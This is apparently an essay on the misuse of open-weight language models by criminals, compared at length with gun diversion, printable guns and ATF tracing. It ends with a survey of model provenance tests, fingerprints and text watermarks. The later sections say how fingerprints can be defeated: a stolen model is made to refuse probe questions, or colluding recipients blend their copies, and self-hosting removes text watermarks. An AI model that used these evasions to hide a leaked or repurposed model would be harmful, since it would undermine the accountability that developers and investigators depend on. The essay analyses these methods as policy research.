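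Kriminal also uses two models whose weights are public, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Its operators send requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to companies that host the models, and don't seem to run either model themselves. So a criminal can use an open-weight model without having its weights, and in that case a company can still refuse the requests.

### When a host removes a model

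Hugging Face can stop offering a model to new users, but it can't stop people from using copies they already have. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site removed one model whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", and many were still there in November.

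Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face does not screen uncensored models before users publish them and steps in only after someone complains. When Transformer asked about another kind of banned content for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, however, a company spokeswoman said that staff were always working to identify it, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not say whether staff search for it without a report.

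Copies of a model can spread before its developer withdraws it. Microsoft released WizardLM 2 in 2024 and withdrew it within hours because its researchers had forgotten to run a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. These copies came from Microsoft's brief public release rather than from theft.

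A larger removal happened after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data. An account that had posted 936 compressed copies, 11% of all those in the study, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Garcia and colleagues state that copies of these models remain elsewhere, but they don't say how many of the 936 are still available or how hard they are to find.

Removing a model may have an effect even when copies survive. About 33% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had also spread to five other large hosting sites, so deleting the rest from Hugging Face would leave newcomers with fewer places to look. If developers mostly choose whatever is easiest to install, as the figures on Ollama suggest, a model that survives only on obscure sites will probably attract fewer of them. Whether that would prevent any harm is a question of marginal risk,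 since the same people could switch to another model.

### What nobody has counted

Researchers can count uncensored models, their downloads and the applications built on them. People can easily mistake these figures for the number of malicious users, which none of them measures.

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 language models that lack guardrails, which would be about 1.7% of the more than 700,000 that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. That share is close to the 2% to 3% of American guns that police eventually recover only by coincidence. The gun figure counts guns that turned up in crime, while most of the models without guardrails may never have harmed anyone, and some models that still have their guardrails may have been useful to criminals.

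Published download counts don't give a reliable estimate of uncensored models' share of downloads. ThreatDown counted 6,644 openly labelled uncensored models in July 2026, and SiliconANGLE reports that they had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, or about 35 million a month. Dividing 22 million by 35 million gives uncensored models more than half of the site's downloads. That share is hard to believe, and it is probably so high because total downloads are now far above their five-year average.

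Even a correct download total would not give the number of users. An automated system may download the same file every time it restarts, and a hobbyist may try ten versions in an evening. But one download can also supply a chatbot that has thousands of customers, and the total omits copies that people share by BitTorrent or memory stick.

Services that sell to criminals know how many customers they have, but they have reasons to exaggerate the number. Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures were true, users had sent an average of about eight messages each, which suggests that most were curious about the service rather than regularly using it for crime.

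To calculate a diversion rate for open weights, researchers would need to know how many people used a model over some period and how many of them used it for a crime. Nobody has measured either. Police can count the guns they recover, but investigators who find a fraudulent email or malware usually can't tell whether a model helped write it, or which one.

Interviews with offenders could fill part of the gap, as the Chicago Inmate Survey did for guns. Researchers could ask people convicted of fraud or hacking which models they used, whether they downloaded them or bought access, and what they would have done without them. No such survey seems to exist yet.

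## What free copying does to a diversion rate

A burglar who steals a pistol deprives its owner of it, but an intruder who copies a developer's weights leaves the developer's copy in place and can give copies to anyone while keeping his own. Economists would call the gun a rival good, because one person's use of it stops someone else from using it, and the weights non-rival. A diversion rate is useful as a forecast only if each diversion adds a limited amount of harm, so free copying undermines the idea that weights might leak at a rate like that of guns.

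### Why a rate can forecast gun crime

A diverted gun arms one person at a time. Criminals do share guns, but the lender can't use the gun until he gets it back. In a 2004 survey that Cook analysed, about 16% of the young men recently sent to state prison for a crime in which they had a gun said they had rented it, borrowed it or been holding it for someone.

Cook notes that criminals also lose guns, because they sell some for cash and police and thieves take others. By one estimate, people who begin offending as youths stop after an average of five years, so each new group of offenders has to find its own guns. Cook, Ludwig and colleagues (2007), in *Underground Gun Markets*, found considerable transaction costs in Chicago's underground market, probably because the trade there is illegal and "thin", with few people buying or selling at any one time.

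A simple equation describes how the number of guns in criminal hands changes from one year to the next:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + dL − (s + x)Gₜ

G is the number of guns that criminals hold, L is the lawful stock, and d is the share of that stock diverted in a year. Police seize a share s of the criminals' guns each year, and a share x leaves in other ways, such as breaking or ending up in a river. A sale from one criminal to another doesn't change G. The number of guns stops changing when as many come in as go out, which happens when

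G = dL / (s + x)

Nobody knows the real values, but the equation can be illustrated with invented ones. Suppose that each year 600,000 guns are diverted and criminals lose 40% of the guns they hold. The number they hold will level off at 1.5 million. If diversion then halves, that number falls to 1.2 million after one year and 1.02 million after two, and settles at 750,000. Halving the diversion rate therefore halves the number of guns in criminal hands, though it takes several years.

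The inflow is also fairly predictable because it is the sum of many small events. Among 1,000 owners, the number who have a gun stolen might easily be zero one year and six the next. Across the country's roughly 73 million gun owners, most of these ups and downs cancel out.

Cook and Pollack (2017), in *The Underground Gun Market*, expect an even quicker response. They argue that if police could block every transaction that arms young people, gang members and others who cannot legally have guns, gun violence would fall to a fraction of its current level within six months. With the invented numbers above, criminals would still have 77% of their guns six months after all diversion ended. The results differ because Cook and Pollack's thought experiment also blocks sales and loans between criminals. They rely on evidence that most offenders get a gun only shortly before they use it, but much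 of that evidence comes from people whom police had caught, and those who avoid arrest may keep their guns longer.

### The same equation for a file

Once anyone can download a model, the number of malicious users who have it follows a different equation:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + n − aCₜ

C is the number of malicious users with a working copy, n is the number who get one during the year, and a is the share who stop using theirs. The diversion rate and the lawful stock no longer appear in the equation. The value of n depends on how many people want the model for a harmful purpose and can run it, regardless of whether the file came from one careless recipient or 50.

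| | Guns | Weights that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on lawful holders | Each diversion takes a gun from the lawful stock | None |
| New supply to criminals | Diversion rate × lawful stock | Number of people who want the model and can run it |
| Police seizure | The criminal has to find another gun | The criminal can download the file again |
| Other losses | Guns break or get thrown away | Users switch to a better model |

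Seizure loses most of its effect when copying is free. A man in Chicago who loses his pistol to the police may need $200 and several weeks to replace it, but a man whose laptop is seized can download the same weights onto another one that evening. Arresting him still helps, because it stops him from using another copy.

Recovering stolen model weights also doesn't help as much as recovering a stolen gun. In the survey by Hemenway and colleagues, victims recovered at least one gun after 28% of thefts, and the thief could no longer use that gun. By the time police return a stolen hard drive containing a model's weights, the thief may already have posted them online.

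For a gated release, the diversion rate still matters until the first public leak. Further leaks of the same file add almost nothing, so the quantity to forecast is the chance of at least one diversion, rather than the expected number, as it would be for guns.

### The chance of at least one leak

In the theft survey, about 1.4% of gun owners had a gun stolen in five years, or roughly 0.28% a year. At that rate, about 2.8 of every 1,000 owners would have a gun stolen in a typical year, and criminals would gain a handful of guns.

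Now suppose that a developer gives the same weights to 1,000 approved recipients, and that each has a 0.28% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.9972 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.0028)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 94%

| Approved recipients | Expected leaks in a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in five years |
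|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 3% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 24% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 94% | over 99.9% |

The chance that at least one of 1,000 gun owners has a gun stolen is also 94%. That figure is not very worrying, because one theft doesn't make the other owners' guns any easier for criminals to get.

The gun theft rate is only an illustration. Thefts of pistols from homes and cars don't show how well a university guards its servers, and nobody has measured a leak rate for gated weights. The rate is imprecise even for guns. The survey's margin of error alone would put the yearly chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients anywhere from 83% to 97%. To keep that chance down to 5%, each recipient's yearly risk would have to be about 1/55 of the gun theft rate.

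The calculation also assumes that the leaks are independent, which could fail in several ways. Differences in how careful the recipients are don't change the result much. Suppose 900 of them each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the other 100 each have a 1.9% chance. The average is still 0.28%, and the chance of at least one leak is still 94%. But a developer who could identify and refuse the careless 100 would cut that chance to 59%. Among gun owners, the risk of theft varied about threefold depending on how they carried and stored their guns.

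Shared causes matter far more. If the 1,000 recipients work at 50 institutions, and the 20 at each institution use a single copy on one server, there are only 50 places for a leak to start. At 0.28% each, the chance of at least one leak falls to 13%. Leaks might also cluster in time. If recipients carried no risk in nine years out of ten, but a flaw in widely used software raised each one's risk to 2.8% in the tenth, the average would still be 0.28%. The chance of at least one leak in a random year would be about 10%, though a leak would be almost certain in the bad year.

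Deliberate attacks could instead raise the risk. Hemenway and colleagues note that most gun thieves seem to take an opportunity rather than set out to get a weapon. Someone who wants a particular model might try one recipient after another until he finds one with weak security. Each new recipient would then give him another chance, and he will try harder for a more valuable model. A rate based on opportunistic thefts would be too low in that case.

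Not every leak makes a file public, either. The LLaMA leak did, but a foreign intelligence service that stole a model might well keep it to itself. If only one leak in four put the weights on a public website, the chance of a public leak from 1,000 recipients would be about 50% a year.

None of this arithmetic applies to public release, since anyone can have the weights from the first day.

### Hardware and skill

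Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running one can be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that DeepSeek v3, then one of the best open-weight models, needed eight graphics processors costing about $256,000 in total, plus servers. Most people who downloaded it could not have run it at home.

Malicious users had cheaper options. DeepSeek charged customers who used the model on its computers $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $256,000 would have bought more than 230 billion tokens. A malicious user with a small job would have saved a lot of money by using hosted access, although the host could have refused his requests. Renting processors by the hour would have cost him more per answer but kept the model under his control. He could also have used a smaller model or a compressed copy. Compression can halve the memory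 that the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up, from 810 to 405 gigabytes.

Unlike weights, which can be copied freely, a chip that is busy with one person's work isn't available for another's. Police can also seize a server, and a cloud company can close an account. Part of the gun equation therefore applies again to harms that need a lot of computing, such as running hundreds of automated attacks at once. It hardly applies to a single set of dangerous instructions, because a rented machine could produce them in minutes.

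Someone who has a model also needs skill to do harm with it. Using a gun takes very little skill since, as Cook points out, it lets even a weak or hesitant attacker kill quickly and from a distance. More complicated crimes often fail for lack of skill. A 2026 blog essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, mentions that the median death toll of the non-state bioterrorism incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero.

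But a model may supply some of the missing skill, which is largely why people worry about releasing one. It can explain a technical step, write the code for it and suggest what to try when it fails. Solaiman and colleagues add that easy chat interfaces help people with little technical knowledge, including malicious ones. The skill a crime requires may therefore fall with each new model.

### How models age

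Guns last a long time. According to UChicago News, guns that police recover from crimes are often a decade old. A pistol from 2013 is about as dangerous to an unarmed person now as it was when new.

Models become outdated much faster than guns. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and that this gap has stayed about the same for several years. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. So even the best model a malicious user can download is usually some months behind the best closed one, and a newer open release will probably overtake it before long.

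Someone with a copy of the weights also can't do much to keep it up to date. Training the next model takes far more computing than running the current one, so people who can use the weights still can't build a successor. According to Astral Codex Ten, some early critics of open AI had feared that anyone with the weights could become a leading laboratory.

Ageing makes some kinds of misuse harder, but not all. Weights don't wear out, so a model that could write a convincing fraudulent email in 2024 can write the same email in 2034. Age matters more where defenders improve. An old model's training data may cover only software flaws that companies have since fixed, while defenders can use a newer model to look for the remaining ones. An old model's marginal risk also falls as better tools become available, but only because malicious users have those tools too.

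The gap between open and closed models also only delays public access to dangerous abilities. If the best hosted model gains a dangerous ability today and the gap stays the same, people will be able to download a model with that ability in about six months. Astral Codex Ten argues that the delay is useful because it gives defenders a warning and time to prepare. How useful it is depends on what they can do in that time. A company can fix a software flaw in a few weeks, but a country probably can't build new vaccine factories in six months.

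### Printable guns

Printable gun designs fall between guns and model weights. Anyone can copy the file for free, but a copy can't hurt anyone until someone makes a gun from it.

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by the law student Cody Wilson, released the design for the Liberator, which the V&A's *The Liberator* describes as the world's first 3D-printed gun. By the group's own count, people downloaded the design 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, the US State Department demanded that Wilson take down the files for the Liberator and nine other printable gun components. The department argued that sharing them violated arms export law.

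Wilson removed the files from his group's site, but he said that removing them from public access altogether might be "an impossible standard", according to Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down*. The plans were soon circulating on BitTorrent, Digital Trends' *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order* reported. A decade later, *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) listed 2,133 entries for printable gun designs on ordinary websites. More than 70 were for the Liberator or a variant, and they came from more than ten sources.

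The downloads led to very few known crimes. In *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024) searched news and police reports worldwide and found 186 cases involving printed guns or parts between 2014 and August 2023. Only 14 involved guns that were almost entirely printed, like the Liberator. That is about one case for every 7,000 downloads made in the first two days. Police eventually recover perhaps 2% to 3% of ordinary American guns, a share more than a hundred times as large.

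The one-in-7,000 figure is very rough. It leaves out every download after the second day, and some of the 14 cases involved other designs. On the other hand, many cases never reach the news, and one case can involve several guns. Even so, most people who downloaded the Liberator were probably just curious. Those who did want a gun had good reason to choose a different kind, because fully printed guns are less reliable and durable, and Americans in particular could easily get a factory-made one.

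The number of cases worldwide stayed in single digits each year until 2020, then rose sharply from 2021 to dozens a year. For several years before the rise, the danger had seemed exaggerated. Walther (2014), in *Printing Insecurity?*, called the early reaction hype and argued that existing arms controls were adequate, though he added that governments should keep watching the technology.

Better designs explain part of the rise. The FGC-9, released in 2020, combines printed parts with unregulated metal ones, such as a tube for the barrel, and it turned up in 46 of the 186 cases. Another 87 cases involved printed frames or receivers fitted with parts from ordinary guns. Suitable printers were also cheap by then. Of the 106 printers that police found, 52 were from a single popular series, and most of the identified models sold for less than €600. Police had begun to publish more reports, so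 the real increase may be smaller than it looks. In only eight of the cases did someone fire a gun with printed parts.

Twenty American cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Everytown figures in WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), though these remain a small share of the guns those cities recover. In 2026, New York police had seized 199 privately made firearms of all kinds by 10 August, about 6% of all the guns they seized. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that this was down from 304 in the same period of 2024, but that police were still finding a growing number of printed ones. The two trends can differ because the total also includes guns built from kits.

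Printing may be more attractive where ordinary guns are hard to get. New Zealand police seized 67 illegal guns and 1,489 printed parts in one week in October 2026, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). That same week, police raided a house near Christchurch and found five printers, one of them running, along with five working printed guns and hundreds of parts. They charged the man they arrested with offences including having a digital blueprint with intent to make a gun illegally, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026).

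Police can still seize printed guns, so the gun equation applies to them, except that the inflow depends on how many people print guns and how many each makes rather than on the size of the lawful stock. Removing guns from circulation does less good if their owners can cheaply make more. One American boasted of collecting $21,000 in gift cards by handing in printed guns and parts at a police buyback. His materials had cost about $50, not counting the printer.

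People also pay for printed guns even though the designs are free. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found sellers in Europe asking between €900 and €2,500 for an FGC-9. Buyers are probably paying mostly for someone else's work, skill and willingness to break the law. Similarly, criminals who subscribe to chatbots built on open-weight models are paying for something even though they could download the same models for free.

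The Liberator's history is a reason not to treat downloads of a model as a measure of crime, or to take much comfort from a low rate of misuse in the first few years. The number of cases rose long after the files had spread, once designs improved and printers became cheap. Misuse of a model could rise even faster after such a change, because someone who has a model running can use it for a second crime straight away, whereas printing a second gun takes more plastic and many more hours.

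## Serial numbers, unserialised guns and marks in model weights

Police can seize a printed gun but usually can't trace it, because a trace starts from a serial number and few home-made guns have one. Public model weights seem even harder to trace because every copy is identical, although a copy can reveal more than people often assume. People also often overestimate how much a serial number reveals about a gun.

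### From a serial number to a buyer

The Gun Control Act requires licensed makers and importers to mark every gun with a serial number on its frame or receiver, together with details such as the maker's name and the calibre. Dealers' records connect that number to a buyer. There is no central register to search, because Congress has restricted ATF's handling of dealers' records since 1986 and permanently barred it in 2012 from spending money to centralise them. ATF staff therefore follow each gun from one business to the next, in steps that ATF's *National Tracing Center Overview* (2023) sets out:

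1. A police agency sends ATF the gun's markings, usually through a website called eTrace.
2. ATF checks the description against its reference tables. Police initially misidentify about 30% of guns, but staff can correct most of the errors.
3. Staff search the records ATF already holds, such as reports of multiple handgun sales, reports of thefts from dealers, and the files of dealers that have closed.
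4. If nothing matches, they ask the maker or importer who bought the gun, then ask the wholesaler, then the shop. Each business has 24 hours to answer.
5. Someone finds the form that the buyer filled in at the shop, and ATF passes the buyer's name to the police.

A dealer that closes must send its records to ATF, and staff used these records to complete 46% of traces in 2022 and 2023. ATF received 65 million pages in 2021 and had a backlog of 47 million pages.

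ATF traced 79.8% of the crime guns that American police recovered in 2023 and submitted for tracing, up from 74.7% in 2017. It also reports a higher completion rate, 84.3% of all requests received in 2021, but that rate counts a trace as complete once staff have confirmed the maker or importer, even if they never find a buyer. Of the 2021 requests, 8.5% failed because the gun's description was invalid or inadequate, 3.7% because they duplicated another request, and 3.2% because the gun was older than the 1968 law.

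A successful trace normally identifies the gun's first retail buyer. ATF can sometimes identify a later buyer if the gun went back to a dealer who resold it, and its programme for finding such resales helped complete 5.6% of traces in 2021. ATF can't trace private sales, which is one reason the recorded buyer is the person found with the gun in only about a fifth of cases where police identify a possessor.

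Between 2019 and 2023, ATF traced 25,414 crime guns that a government agency had once owned or that police had held, for instance as evidence. Ten states require police to sell guns they no longer need. These guns have often changed hands since the police sold them, so ATF may be unable to work out their time-to-crime.

### What police get from a trace

The buyer's name gives detectives someone to question. If he says he still has the pistol, or can't explain how a stranger got it, they have reason to look for a straw purchase. The purchase form then becomes evidence, and ATF certifies copies of such records for prosecutors and provides staff to testify about them.

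ATF also uses traces to select dealers for extra reporting. A dealer with 25 or more guns traced to it in a calendar year, each with a time-to-crime of three years or less, must send ATF a quarterly list of the used guns it acquires. The list omits buyers' names, but it lets ATF link a second-hand gun to the shop that resold it. By 2021, dealers had reported 10.6 million used guns this way, and the lists had helped with 190,598 traces.

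The threshold is a plain count that isn't adjusted for a shop's sales, so big shops reach it more easily. The *factsheet firearms tracing* from NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, calls a trace request "simply a law enforcement tool" and denies that it indicates wrongdoing. That is right about a single trace, but that reasoning does not extend to a large shop whose guns turn up in crime several times as often as its sales would predict.

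Most national statistics on diversion are a by-product of tracing. Without traces, nobody could calculate a national time-to-crime or tell how many crime guns had crossed a state line. The statistics include only guns with a usable serial number and a surviving record, so they cover a smaller share of crime guns as unserialised guns spread.

### Guns without a number

Some criminals file or drill the serial number off a factory-made gun. Police asked ATF to trace 9,362 guns with obliterated numbers in 2021, or 1.7% of all trace requests, and ATF traced 23% of them. Its success rate for such guns since 2000 was 28%. Damaging the number therefore usually protects the seller, but forensic work can recover some numbers.

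A privately made firearm is usually made without a serial number. Police recovered and submitted for tracing 1,629 suspected privately made firearms in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*. Their share of all crime guns submitted for tracing rose from about 0.5% to 5.3%. ATF attributes the increase partly to more people making them and partly to police getting better at recognising and reporting them. It thinks police hold many more that they have not submitted.

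The count includes conversion devices, which can't fire a shot by themselves but which federal law treats as machine guns even when they aren't fitted to anything. Police submitted 2,924 of these in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. If none of them was attached to a home-made gun, the number of guns fell from about 24,300 to 21,700, while the published total rose slightly. Conversion devices also help explain why North Dakota, despite its small population, ranks ninth among the states for privately made firearms in those two years, with 998. It reported 980 of the devices between 2019 and 2023.

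California had the problem earliest and still has the most cases. Laqueur and colleagues estimated that privately made firearms were about 20% of the crime guns recovered there in 2021, after first appearing in noticeable numbers around 2015. The share was close to 30% in San Francisco and San Diego, but only 10% in Los Angeles in 2020. The state's records had no category for such guns, so the researchers counted guns whose maker police had entered as unknown, which could include a few factory-made guns with poor paperwork.

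Unserialised guns made up 13% of the guns recovered in violent crimes in California. Since 2019 the state has required owners to get a serial number for a home-made gun, so police can seize one just for lacking a number, which raises the share of unserialised guns among weapon offences. ATF's national figures fit that explanation. Police linked about 6% of the privately made firearms recovered between 2017 and 2023 to a homicide or another violent crime, compared with about 13% of traced guns in general from 2019 to 2023. The 6% still includes about 1,700 guns linked to homicides.

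Missing serial numbers are far more common in the trafficking investigations that ATF surveyed, where 76,955 of the 96,811 recovered items (79%) lacked enough information for a trace. After excluding 182 duplicate records, ATF traced 12,313 of the remaining 19,674 items to a buyer, which is 63% of those items but 13% of everything recovered.

The 79% partly reflects the large seizures of silencers and conversion devices mentioned earlier, so it doesn't mean that four in five trafficked guns are home-made. One box of conversion devices can outnumber the guns from dozens of ordinary cases. Only 316 of the 9,708 investigations involved privately made firearms. Cases of unlicensed making accounted for about 8,800 items, including ones that police never recovered. Small home workshops therefore probably weren't the main source of the 76,955, but ATF gives no breakdown that would settle the question.

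Prosecutors can still charge someone over a gun that police can't trace. In 2021, ATF and a drug task force in Wisconsin investigated a man with a felony conviction whom they suspected of printing guns and trading them for methamphetamine. They searched his basement and found the printers, the design files and a finished plastic pistol that an airport-type metal detector failed to pick up. He pleaded guilty to possessing guns illegally and received 46 months in prison. The officers needed evidence about him before they could find the guns, whereas a trace can lead police from a gun to someone they didn't yet suspect.

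### The law on home-made guns

Federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without a serial number, as long as a metal detector can detect the gun. The legal dispute is about businesses that sell kits and nearly finished parts. Sellers used to treat these as ordinary goods, so a customer could buy everything needed for a pistol without a background check.

An ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 changed this by counting some kits, and some unfinished frames and receivers, as firearms. Companies selling them needed a licence and had to add serial numbers, check buyers and keep records. Dealers also had to mark any home-made guns they took into stock. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that the rule's two main definitions went beyond ATF's authority (Justia, *VanDerStok v. Garland*, 2023).

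The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, by seven votes to two. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so they lost once the Court found that the 1968 law covered at least some of the products, such as a kit that a buyer could quickly turn into a working pistol with common tools. The Court did not decide how much work a kit could require and still count as a firearm, and nobody had asked it whether the rule violated the Constitution.

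In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled against ATF on the constitutional questions. The rule lists eight factors for deciding whether someone can "readily" complete a part, including time, expertise and equipment. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), O'Connor found this test too vague to tell people when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. He also found that the rule infringed the right to bear arms, given the long American tradition of private gunsmithing.

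The ruling protects only Defense Distributed, the group that released the Liberator, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. It covers four of Defense Distributed's products and leaves the rule standing elsewhere, according to Josh C in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. ATF may change the rule anyway. According to its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, the agency was still reviewing the rule in May 2026 and promised to seek public comment on any changes. At least 17 states and the District of Columbia have their own laws on home-made guns, which the Texas ruling doesn't affect.

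Ordinary guns could become harder to trace too. Dealers currently have to keep sales records indefinitely. A proposal described in *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* would shorten this to 20 or 30 years and apply a similar limit to ATF's archive of records from closed dealers. Nationally, a 20-year limit would probably prevent few traces, because most traced guns are much newer. It would matter more in places like California, where crime guns have typically been older.

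### What a copy of a model can reveal

An investigator who finds a model behind a criminal chatbot might want to know which base model it came from, which recipient leaked it, or who used it. The evidence differs for each question and depends on how the developer released the weights.

| | Gun | Public weights | Gated release | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which product is it? | Maker's markings | Often possible to tell | Often possible to tell | The provider knows |
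| Whose copy was it? | First buyer, in about 80% of traces | Impossible to tell from identical copies | Possible if each copy has its own mark | Customers receive no copy |
| Who used it? | Not shown by a trace | Not shown by the file | Not shown by the file | Account records, if the account details are genuine |

The simplest identifier is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Two people who download the same weights get the same hash, so it works like a gun's make and model rather than its serial number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the hash can't link an uncensored version to the model it came from.

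Comparing the weights themselves works much better. Training starts from random numbers, and the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them consistently leaves the model's answers unchanged. Two models that started from separate random numbers should therefore match no more closely in their original order than after a shuffle. A retrained copy keeps its parent's order, so the two match closely until one is shuffled. Unrelated models have a one in 100 chance of matching more closely in their original order than after any of 99 random shuffles, and more shuffles can strengthen the evidence that two models are related.

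In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models for a shared origin. They correctly identified every related pair, even where someone had retrained a model extensively. Because a person hiding a model's origin could shuffle its units, they also designed a test that first matches units by how they behave. This test could also identify which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

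These tests require both sets of weights, and an investigator looking at a criminal chatbot usually has only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses answers alone. It checks whether a suspect model agrees with a possible parent more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the models that were derived from another. That is good enough for a lead, but one wrong match in 10 or 20 is a high error rate for a criminal trial. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

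Unusual abilities can also reveal a model's origin. In 2024, developers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest noticed that Llama3-V, a model released by a group of students, could read ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo slips. Their own model had learned to do this from unpublished scans they had made. The students took the model down, and two of them apologised.

### Marks that a developer adds

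A developer can also plant a mark in a model before releasing it. Researchers call these marks watermarks or fingerprints, but use the terms inconsistently. One kind hides a pattern in the weights, and reading it requires the weights file. Another trains the model to give a strange answer to a secret question, so anyone who knows the question can check for the mark through an ordinary chat page. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) taught 11 models to answer a secret prompt with the Japanese word for hedgehog, without affecting how they otherwise behaved.

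A single secret question is a weak safeguard, because anyone who learns it can block it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B without making it noticeably worse at other tasks. They chose answers that were unlikely but not absurd, to make the pairs harder to spot. The pairs persisted after further training on standard data.

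They don't all have to survive. Suppose that an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the planted answer to any one question, and that an investigator asks 20 questions. The chance that it gives five or more planted answers by luck is

C(20,5) × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ + … ≈ 0.0000014

or about one in 700,000, if the answers are independent. A copy that had lost three-quarters of its marks could therefore still be identified.

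Merging, which blends the weights of several models, is a harsher test of a mark than retraining. Cong, Ran and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of mark in *Have You Merged My Model?* A watermark that relied on tiny rounding differences in the weights disappeared from the merged models, while the marks of Xu and colleagues, which rely on secret questions, survived.

Marks in model weights survive ordinary changes more easily than deliberate attacks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) bypassed all ten published fingerprinting schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful. Someone running a stolen model can, for example, make it refuse odd-looking questions or change answers that look planted. A criminal who doesn't expect a check may not bother, just as most people who sell crime guns leave the serial number alone.

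If these tests became routine, researchers could examine a few hundred criminal chatbots and report which base model each was built on. This would be more reliable than asking the chatbots what they are. The results would be the closest thing yet to gun trace data, though they would count models rather than copies.

### A different mark for each recipient

In a gated release, the developer can give each approved recipient a slightly different copy of the weights. Ten marks, each either present or absent, have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is enough to tell 1,000 recipients apart. But if retraining wiped out one mark, the remaining combination might point to an innocent recipient. With 128 random marks, any two copies would differ in about 64 places, so retraining could wipe out quite a few marks and the developer could still identify the right recipient.

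Recipients who work together are harder to catch. Two of them can compare their copies, see where the weights differ and blend the two so that neither pattern of marks remains intact. In 2003, Gábor Tardos worked out how many marks a digital file of any kind needs to identify at least one member of a colluding group. The number grows with the square of the group's size, so a group of ten requires about 25 times as many marks as a group of two. This is a practical reason to want a scheme that can hold thousands of marks.

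At least one developer has marked weights that later leaked. In January 2024, someone posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. He didn't say whether the watermark had identified the customer. A different mark in each recipient's copy of LLaMA might have shown whose copy leaked the year before.

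A mark would identify which recipient's copy had leaked, but not who leaked it. If an intruder broke into a university and took its weights, the mark would point to the university. If 20 researchers there shared one server, the mark would not distinguish between them. A gun trace has the same weakness when it leads to a buyer who says that his pistol was stolen. Identifying the copy also comes too late to contain a public leak, so marks are mainly useful for deterring careless or disloyal recipients and helping the developer decide whom to exclude next time.

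If everyone downloads the same public file, every copy contains the same marks, which can show only which model it is, not who downloaded it. A website could in principle make a separate copy for each account. But many licences allow users to repost the weights, so the mark would identify the first downloader and none of the people who got the file from him. A gun trace works in roughly the same way, except that the dealer has checked the gun buyer's identity, while the downloader may have signed up with a throwaway email address.

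### Who used the model

Running a model doesn't change its weights, so the file holds no record of its users. Investigators might hope to work backwards from the text the model wrote. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to mark such text. Before each word, a secret rule sorts the possible words into two groups, and the software nudges the model towards one group. If ordinary text takes half its words from the favoured group, a 200-word passage should contain about 100 favoured words. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

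The software that runs a model normally adds the watermark, so someone who runs public weights himself can leave it out. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce the watermark themselves, but the models lost this ability after further training on normal text. Even a watermark that survived would show only that a certain model wrote a fraudulent email, and thousands of people might have that model.

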